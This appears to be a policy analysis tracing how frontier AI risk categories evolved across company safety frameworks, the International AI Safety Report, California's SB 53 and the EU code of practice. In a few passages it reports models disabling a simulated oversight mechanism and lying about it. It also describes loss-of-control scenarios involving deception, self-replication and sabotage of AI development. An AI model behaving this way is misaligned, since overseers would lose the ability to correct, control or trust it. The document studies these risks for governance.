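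OpenAI followed in late 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which was closer to a list. Its tracked risk categories were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind released its first framework on 17 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

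All three companies started with some form of weapons risk and autonomy risk. They have kept the weapons category, though its boundaries have changed, and have since revised how they deal with autonomy.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought the abilities it had originally described were dangerous enough to need those safeguards. At the same time, it added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Model autonomy is no longer one of them, and neither is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped entirely, according to *OpenAI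 Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

Google DeepMind's framework covers both loss of human control and the acceleration of AI research, and it links them. Its lowest level in this area is for a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Two higher levels concern AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The company also added a category for harmful manipulation in 2025.

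Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy has four thresholds: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks that in the near term these are most likely to be systems working inside AI companies, where they could influence how the next models are trained and tested.

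Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks, although METR counted cyber operations among the categories of the 2025 version. This is surprising because Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own. The likely explanation is that the policy defines catastrophic risk in terms of the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with cyber attacks in a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law.

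The 2026 rewrite also weakened what Anthropic promises to do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the risk categories have lasted better than the commitments originally tied to them.

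### The Seoul commitments

Most companies wrote their frameworks after the Seoul summit. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the deployment setting, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached them.

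Ministers at the same summit gave examples of severe risks, but the companies' commitments on thresholds list none and let each signatory decide which risks to cover.

A few companies used that freedom. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, built its framework around malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. The chipmaker NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination at scale alongside CBRN and cyber offence. The French developer Mistral signed the commitments but had not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

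Nearly all the other companies chose some version of the list that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Companies could easily see what others were doing. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, lists Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework and METR's comparison as part of the discussion that informed it. The companies also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to help them agree. In June 2025 its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

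### What the twelve frameworks cover

The next table shows the companies' main voluntary frameworks. It is based on METR's December 2025 comparison, but uses later versions of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks. It leaves out the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators.

| Developer | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control or autonomy | AI research automation |
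|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | chemical and biological | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | chemical and biological | yes | no | yes |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta (April 2026) | chemical and biological | yes | yes | no |
| xAI (August 2025) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | as "advanced autonomy" | under autonomy |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | yes |
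| NVIDIA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Magic | biological | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | biological | yes | no | no |
| Naver | biological and chemical | no | yes | no |
| Cohere | no | malware | no | no |

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover at least biological weapons, and ten cover some form of cyber attack. They agree much less on other categories. Seven have a category for loss of control or autonomy, six have one for AI research automation, and only four have both. METR named biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research as the most common threat models. It listed autonomous replication, persuasion and deceptive alignment (a model that pretends to share its developer's goals) among those that only some companies evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum's third domain was autonomous behaviour.

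Some of this disagreement is about labels. Microsoft puts AI research under "advanced autonomy", while OpenAI puts self-improvement under loss of control in its document for regulators. Microsoft has no category for persuasion and none called loss of control, though it arguably covers the second under another name. The labels can still affect the tests. A company that asks whether a model can do a research engineer's job will give it engineering problems, while one that asks whether people could lose control of the model also has to test whether it hides what it is doing.

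A framework may also list a category without saying much about how the company will manage the risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at the organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

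The researchers found that most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. For loss of control, the researchers looked for safeguards, but companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

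The low totals should be read with caution. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a company had written down a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They also compared a very young field with industries that have decades of practice, and acknowledged that low scores might be natural at this stage. The scores predate the 2026 revisions. The field's youth does less to explain the finding about unknown risks, since companies can look for surprises without a mature science of measurement. This is also the main weakness one would expect in companies that settled early on a short list of risks.

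### Frameworks rewritten for the law

In 2025 the EU published its code and California passed SB 53, whose requirements took effect in January 2026. Companies that wanted to satisfy both had to fit their own categories to the official ones. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, dated 13 August 2025, shows how a "hypothetical frontier AI developer" could do this, using the EU code's four specified risks. METR set the CBRN tier at a model whose expert-level guidance would make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. It excluded radiological weapons because it expected them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because it judged that AI could not overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material.

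METR suggested judging this tier partly by comparison with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of all three had taken precautions in case their models had already reached a similar threshold. By the summer of 2025, the biological threshold was affecting how companies released their products.

In November METR added California's requirements to the example, along with a key showing whether each passage came from the EU, SB 53 or neither. It also warned that the example was not what it would recommend if there were no regulations to satisfy.

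Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic's announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By March 2026 the framework also had two tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Future of Life Institute describes as exploratory. The EU code requires that category and SB 53 does not, so Anthropic probably added it to comply with the EU code.

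OpenAI published a single document for both the EU and California on 28 May 2026. It uses the EU's four categories and California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its one-sentence definition of loss of control combines the two sources. The definition starts with the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the EU's wording, and ends with autonomous conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, which comes from California's SB 53.

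Both companies kept their older frameworks, so each now has two definitions of disaster. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that could help someone kill 60 people therefore falls within OpenAI's legal framework, but 60 deaths is well below the level of harm that the Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

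It is less clear how much the new headings have changed what companies test. The public summary of OpenAI's EU framework describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, though the full version may include some. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. METR's August example also left a gap for manipulation, with a note for the developer to define the measurable tier that the EU code requires.

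Google DeepMind and Meta revised their existing frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind's now uses the terms "post-market monitoring", "model-independent information" and "risk acceptance determination", which also appear in the EU code. Its new lower tier for significant harm could also help the company address California's relatively low threshold, though the company does not give that as its reason. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, and Meta said the section on loss of control was new. The Future of Life Institute links these updates to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. Meta's timing fits that explanation, but the company presented the change as a response to more advanced models.

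Company frameworks had earlier served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI. Anthropic said that the frameworks required by the EU code build on its own policy. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. Legislators adopted the format companies had designed, but the categories they put in it did not always match the companies' own.

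Anthropic has continued to argue for its own list of catastrophic risks. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed laws to address four: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and automated research. Compared with the EU's four, this list narrows CBRN to biology and replaces harmful manipulation with automated research.

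## The International AI Safety Report and the reuse of its categories

Legislators who turned company frameworks into law in 2025 could also consult the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey with many of the same headings. The report began at Bletchley, where the countries present agreed, along with the EU and the UN, to support an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI. Judging by the dates and wording, the standard list came only partly from this report. California borrowed from it, but the weapons, cyber and control items were in government texts before its first edition appeared.

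### Who writes it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition of the report. The UK government started the process and provides part of the secretariat. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim version with 75 contributors, came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. More than 100 experts worked on the February 2026 edition.

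An advisory panel comments on drafts of the report. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated its members for the interim version, and the OECD also nominated a member for the next version. The writers decide what goes in, so nominating a panellist does not mean a country has agreed to the contents. China has had a nominee on every panel. The United States sent a Commerce Department official to the first two but is not among the 29 countries on the 2026 panel.

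The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It can conclude that a model helps with virology without concluding that a law should cover that capability. Its headings organise a review of the literature, and anyone who turns one into a legal duty is making a policy choice that the scientists declined to make.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A short list of dangers is one way to act early, but the report gives no rule for choosing what goes on it.

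### Three groups of risk

Every edition sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The third group covers harm that can arise even if nobody misuses AI and each system works as designed.

| Group | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
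| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

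The heading "dual-use science" covers research with a peaceful purpose that someone could also use to make weapons. Fake content includes scams and sexual images made without the subject's consent. A single point of failure arises when many banks or hospitals rely on the same few models, so that one bug could disrupt them all at once. Reliability covers ordinary mistakes with serious results, such as citing a nonexistent case in a legal brief.

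The interim version also had a group of "cross-cutting risk factors", which make several risks worse without being risks themselves. They include competitive pressure on developers to release products quickly and regulation that lags behind the technology. The January 2025 version dropped this group and discussed technical and societal challenges in its chapter on managing risk. It also added a section on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

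### From thirteen risks to eight

The first two editions each had thirteen categories of risk, which differed mostly in name. The 2026 edition has eight. It dropped the sections on bias, the global divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and added one on human autonomy. The new section covers people who stop checking an AI system's output, and AI companions, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of those users show signs of growing loneliness.

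Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They support this choice by citing the Bletchley Declaration's passage on frontier risks, which mentions misuse, control and cybersecurity. A passage that governments negotiated in 2023 therefore helped determine what an independent panel of experts reviewed in 2026.

The change makes the contents page a poor guide to which harms matter most. In 2024, Bengio and his co-authors described bias as a well-documented and unsolved problem, and in January 2025 they gave it a long section with examples from medicine, lending and recruitment. The change in 2026 came from concentrating on questions where scientific understanding is thinnest, not from a finding that bias is harmless. By that standard, a speculative harm is a stronger candidate for inclusion than a well-documented one, though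 a legislator might reasonably put the well-documented harm first.

The writers also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), including economic effects, human rights and democracy, child safety, and a domain that combines security with the environment. This review is much broader than the one Bengio leads on frontier risks.

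Between the two full editions, the experts published two shorter "key updates", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025, last revised June 2026). The October 2025 update, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered advances in capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. With room for only a few risks, the experts chose every risk on the standard list except manipulation, as President Biden's officials had done in Executive Order 14110.

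The November update, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was about safeguards and added no new category of risk. It reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

### The evidence under the headings

The International AI Safety Report lists weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control as risks in all three editions. The evidence for these risks changed a great deal across the editions, and much of it was weak in 2024.

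On biological weapons, Bengio and his co-authors found no strong evidence in May 2024 that existing systems posed a risk. The few available studies did not clearly show that a model helped more than the internet. In January 2025 they cited tests of OpenAI's o1 model in which evaluators preferred its plans for producing biological threats to those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. A year later they reported that o1's successor, o3, had outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

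The cyber section changed in much the same way. The interim version found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks. The 2026 edition described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. It considered only evidence published before December 2025, so it omits Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026.

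The findings on manipulation changed less. In 2024 the experts already cited a study in which AI systems were as persuasive as people in short debates. In another study, three rounds of conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 15–20%, an effect that lasted up to two months. But the experts doubted that a shortage of persuasive text was what limited propagandists, since getting content in front of people may be harder than writing it. In 2026 they described real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

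The experts wrote in both 2024 and 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. The 2026 edition added laboratory results in which some models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The experts remained divided on whether such behaviour could ever lead to disaster.

The headings therefore predate most of this evidence. In 2024 the experts included biological weapons because future threats were "hard to rule out", which justifies investigating a danger more than legislating against it. Lawmakers in 2025 had better grounds than the officials who wrote the first lists, at least for biological weapons and cyber attacks.

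### How the report's headings fit the standard list

| Standard list | Place in the report | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Malicious use | The report assesses biological and chemical weapons but has no section on radiological or nuclear ones |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Little difference in subject |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use | The first two editions concentrate on public opinion |
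| Loss of control | Malfunctions | The 2026 definition covers only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly |

Because of the last difference, an incident in which engineers spent an afternoon unable to stop a model and then succeeded might meet the EU's description of loss of control, but it would not meet the 2026 report's. The report also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer govern the outcome. It discusses similar scenarios under human autonomy, as a systemic risk.

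Most policy instruments leave out the other headings. Labour-market effects have appeared in every edition, but not in any of the early government lists of frontier dangers or in the standard list. Human autonomy is missing too, except where it overlaps with manipulation. Effects on wages, like the structural risks that Shevlane and colleagues set aside, are hard to find by testing a model. Reliability is easier to test, but most reliability failures are too small to count as catastrophes.

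The report and the EU code use "systemic risk" in different senses that are easy to confuse, so the shared term is little evidence that they agree. The 2026 edition of the report warns in a footnote that the EU uses the term differently. A company that assessed everything under the report's "systemic risks" heading would study jobs and human autonomy, but none of the four risks that the EU code specifies, which the report lists under malicious use and malfunctions.

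### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The interim version of the report assessed only biological weapons risks. It left out chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because there was too little scientific work on them. At the summit where the experts presented that version, ministers named both chemical and biological weapons as a source of severe risk, so they must have taken the chemical part from another source.

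In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report added chemical weapons but left out nuclear and radiological weapons. Bengio and his co-authors explained that experts consider the risk of AI spreading these weapons lower, mainly because the materials are so hard to get. OpenAI gives a similar reason for concentrating its safeguards on biology and chemistry. The weapons section of the 2026 edition again covers only biological and chemical risks, and the report uses "CBRN" when describing what companies do.

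The International AI Safety Report raised a separate nuclear danger in 2025. Some experts fear that if a government let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, a critical error or a loss of control would become more likely. This danger doesn't involve uplift, because the government already has the weapons, so tests for help with bomb-making wouldn't detect it.

The G7 code, Recital 110, the EU code and the American state laws all include nuclear weapons. Their drafters could not have taken the full CBRN category from the report, which did not assess half of it. The category was already in the executive order and the G7 code in October 2023, before work on the report had begun.

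### What California borrowed

Similar headings are weak evidence of borrowing, because the same dangers were already widely discussed. A citation is much better evidence, and so is unusual wording that two documents share, such as the White House wording that reappears in the EU text without a comma.

After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report cites the January 2025 international report and sets out risks in the same three groups, with nearly the same sub-categories, from fake content to copyright. It also says that evidence on CBRN weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

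The two reports also share contributors. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a lead writer of the Californian report and belonged to the writing group for the Bengio edition that it cites. This overlap makes the borrowing unsurprising and means the Californian report is not independent confirmation of the taxonomy.

SB 53 followed in September. In the findings that open the statute, the legislature credits the working group with recommending "sound principles" for AI policy. It does not mention the international report, but the wording is close:

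| Interim report, May 2024 | SB 53 findings, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Groups headed "malicious use" and "malfunctions" | "both malicious uses and malfunctions" |
| "large-scale labour market impacts" | none |
| "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" | "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks" |
| "society losing control over general-purpose AI" | "loss of control" |

The last three rows come from a single sentence in the interim version's summary. The legislature kept the sentence's order but left out the labour market. "AI-enabled hacking" is distinctive because most policy texts refer to cyber attacks or cyber capabilities. Naming biological attacks without chemical ones is also distinctive. These phrases are less strange than "an entire domain activity", and a drafter could have arrived at them independently. But together with the pairing of malicious uses and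 malfunctions, and the citation in the working group's report, they make borrowing very likely, either directly or through an intermediate text.

However, the statute's binding definition of catastrophic risk covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, which suggests that it draws on the executive order. The legislature seems to have used the scientists' language to explain why it was acting and an older list to decide what companies must do.

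### The EU code

There is less evidence that the EU code reused the report's categories. Its appendix cites no source for its definitions of the four specified risks. The drafters worked between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025, so they could have read both the interim version of the report and the January edition, and Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. The report probably had some influence on the discussion.

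The code's list itself does not show the report's influence. The code's drafters drew on Recital 110 of the AI Act, which already covered weapons, cyber attacks and control. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the report's interim version came out. The code and the first two editions of the report share the label "cyber offence", but Shevlane and colleagues had used it in 2023. The four categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, are closer to the code's four than the categories in any edition of the report.

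By 2026 the International AI Safety Report was also borrowing from the policies that had borrowed from it. Bengio and colleagues describe the EU code, SB 53 and the company frameworks in their chapter on managing risk, and they use companies' tests as evidence in the chapter on the risks themselves. Their chart of AI performance on tasks related to biological and chemical weapons uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies run such tests partly because their own frameworks list these weapons as a danger. The report and the frameworks therefore rely on some of the same test results when they agree that biological weapons deserve attention.

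## The EU code of practice and its four specified risks

The EU code of practice is the most complete official version of the standard list, because it makes all four categories compulsory for companies that sign its safety chapter. The AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models name none of the four and refer only to broad kinds of harm. Independent experts chose the four risks between October 2024 and July 2025, after starting with six.

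### From the AI Act to the code

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, final text, July 2025) repeats the definition at the start of its appendix on risks. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the businesses that build products on it.

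High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Read strictly, this definition means that a danger might stop counting as systemic once every cheap model poses it, because it would no longer be specific to the frontier. The code's fixed list avoids this problem for four risks, because signatories must assess them in every model the chapter covers.

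Article 55 contains the duties, which *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) quotes in full. Providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These articles require providers to look for systemic risks but do not specify which ones.

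Article 56 fills this gap with codes of practice. Its first paragraph directs the AI Office to encourage codes that take account of international approaches, a phrase that also introduces the borrowed list in Recital 110. Under the Act, a code should also help establish "a risk taxonomy of the type and nature of the systemic risks". The drafters therefore had a legal reason to consult the lists other governments were using.

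The code is voluntary, and Samwald and colleagues warn that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Its main attraction is that it makes enforcement more predictable, because the European Commission concentrates on checking whether companies that sign keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign still has every duty in Article 55 and must find its own way to show that it meets them.

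### How the appendix sorts risks

Appendix 1 of the safety chapter filters risks, starting with the five types of harm from Article 3(65). Almost anything that could go wrong with a model fits at least one of these.

Under the code, a systemic risk must have three "essential characteristics", which restate the tests in the legal definition. Six "contributing characteristics" also support classifying a risk as systemic, though the code sets no minimum number of these. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, set off chain reactions, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

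A model that helped someone design a pandemic virus would have most of the six characteristics. Biased lending decisions by a widely used model would clearly have one, reach, and perhaps a second if the damage to people's credit records were hard to undo. The characteristics therefore fit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many ordinary decisions.

The third part lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 features of the model or its surroundings. The capabilities include automating AI research, and the propensities include discriminatory bias. A company must take both into account when it looks for systemic risks, but neither is one of the four risks it must always assess.

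### The four definitions

The CBRN risk covers enabling "attacks or accidents", so it does not require intent to harm. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which applies to a novice who could not have made a weapon alone, and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, which applies to an expert who could now make a worse one. The definition covers the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of both weapons and materials.

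The code applies the same two tests to cyber offence, but only for "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". An attack must be both large-scale and sophisticated, so millions of crude phishing emails would not qualify, and a sophisticated intrusion into one small firm may not either. The code's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling.

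Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed either at a large public or at a few people who make high-stakes decisions. The methods are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. Samwald and colleagues single out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. They don't define "strategic", so it's unclear whether the definition covers a chatbot that flatters millions of users into false beliefs without anyone having planned it.

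Loss of control is "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other three definitions are about what a model enables, but this one describes a failure and sets no minimum amount of harm. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model "autonomously creating or improving" other AI systems. Taken literally, the definition would cover a model that ignored a stop command for ten seconds. To guard against such readings, the drafters included a recital under which signatories are to settle doubts by considering the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition of systemic risk.

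None of the definitions contains a number. The American state laws set thresholds in deaths and dollars, but a signatory to the EU code has to decide for itself what "significantly" and "large-scale" mean, then defend its answer to the AI Office.

### Two ways to identify a risk

Under Measure 2.1, the four specified risks automatically go on a company's list. The company cannot remove one by arguing that its model does not pose that risk, though it can reach that conclusion after the assessment.

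To identify systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, the company first lists risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic, using the five types of harm. It must consider what it knows about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel. It then analyses each risk's characteristics and sources and decides which risks are systemic.

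A developer whose model powers a popular companion app, for example, should at least put emotional dependence on its first list of risks, because public mental health is among the examples that companies must draw on. At the next step, it could drop the risk by arguing that much weaker models have the same effect, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The company must describe its search for risks in its report to the AI Office. Officials can challenge a search that they consider inadequate, but the company makes the first judgement and has an interest in keeping the list short.

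### One risk from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at writing and testing software. Cyber offence is already on its list of risks, so the company starts by writing scenarios. In one, a criminal group with modest skills uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and locks the records of forty hospitals.

The company gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as incident databases, forecasts and interviews with security staff. It tests whether the model can find and exploit flaws, and runs open-ended tests that might reveal something nobody thought to look for. It then works out how the abilities it has found could lead to the locked records, and estimates how likely and severe that outcome is.

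Next it compares the result with its risk tiers. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues gave an example of a tier to show the format, without endorsing its content. A model would reach this tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state cyber organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The example required a level of protection for the model's weights that the drafters noted did not yet exist.

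A model that falls just short of such a tier does not necessarily pass, because the company must add a safety margin. The margin allows for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, that the model will improve after the assessment, or that attackers will get around the safeguards. The company must judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before it continues to develop the model, uses it internally or sells it.

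Monitoring continues after release. Outside evaluators normally get free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous, for the risk in question, than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference, even if it has not gone through the code's own assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

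The drafters loosened the central test as they revised the code. In December 2024 they wanted risk tiers to be set, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They dropped this in March 2025 because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers differently. The March draft still required, for each compulsory risk, a tier at which the company would consider the risk unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not reached. Two companies with nearly identical models could therefore both follow the code and make opposite decisions.

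### From six risks to four

The AI Office appointed thirteen experts to lead drafting of the whole code, and more than 1,400 people took part, according to the European Commission. The compulsory list of risks changed in every draft.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
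| Cyber offence | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Manipulation | compulsory, with disinformation | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Loss of control | compulsory | compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | compulsory | compulsory |
| AI research automation | compulsory | part of loss of human oversight | part of loss of control | possible cause of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | compulsory | compulsory | for "potential consideration" | example in the compulsory search |
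| Other fundamental rights | companies "may" consider them | companies commit to considering them | for "potential consideration" | type of harm in the compulsory search |

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues removed the separate entry for AI research automation in December 2024, in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They gave no specific reason, but it was probably because, as they clarified, capabilities "are not risks in themselves". Speeding up research is a capability, and whether it causes harm depends on what follows. A drawback of the change is that the final definition mentions models that create or improve AI "autonomously", so it fits less well if human researchers remain in charge but use a model to work ten times faster.

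The second draft also contains the best evidence of how the drafters chose their list. Under its criteria, a risk should have enough recognition in major international frameworks, of which the drafters named four: the G7 code, the interim International AI Safety Report, and papers from a UN advisory body and the OECD. The model's provider should be able to assess the risk, and someone, such as a developer or a scientist, should already have shown that parts of it can be assessed.

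These criteria show that the drafters consulted the scientists' report when they drew up the list, although the report's categories differ from the code's. The criteria also favour risks that companies were already testing for. But they do not explain why the drafters left out discrimination, which appears in both the G7 code and the interim report and which developers had been measuring for years.

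The third draft, in March 2025, removed discrimination from the compulsory list. Fundamental rights had never had a separate entry and were covered only through discrimination and the December entry on manipulation, which mentioned "risks to fundamental rights or democratic values". The third draft removed that phrase too. Its new definition of manipulation applied only when a person took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale.

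### The negotiators' protest

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European arm of a digital rights group, objected within days that the compulsory list no longer included any of the AI Act's examples of risks to fundamental rights. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* (2025) reported that a week later, on 25 March, members of the European Parliament's negotiating team for the Act and the minister who had led for the member states also objected in a letter to the Commission.

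Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, published the letter in full. The negotiators complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and wrote that "this was never the intention". They argued that the drafters had confused which providers the rules cover with which risks those providers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help decide whether its provider is covered, but a covered provider must assess every systemic risk the model poses. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Meyer he thought there was pressure from the United States, where the Trump administration was hostile to European technology rules. He offered no evidence that this had influenced the drafters.

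The drafters had already given their reasons in notes to the third draft. They had "sharpened" the list to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act or other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, would address them better. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and researchers, quotes or summarises two more arguments from an explanatory document by the chairs. The first is that building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using" would make compliance easier. The second is that harm to fundamental rights arises more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model.

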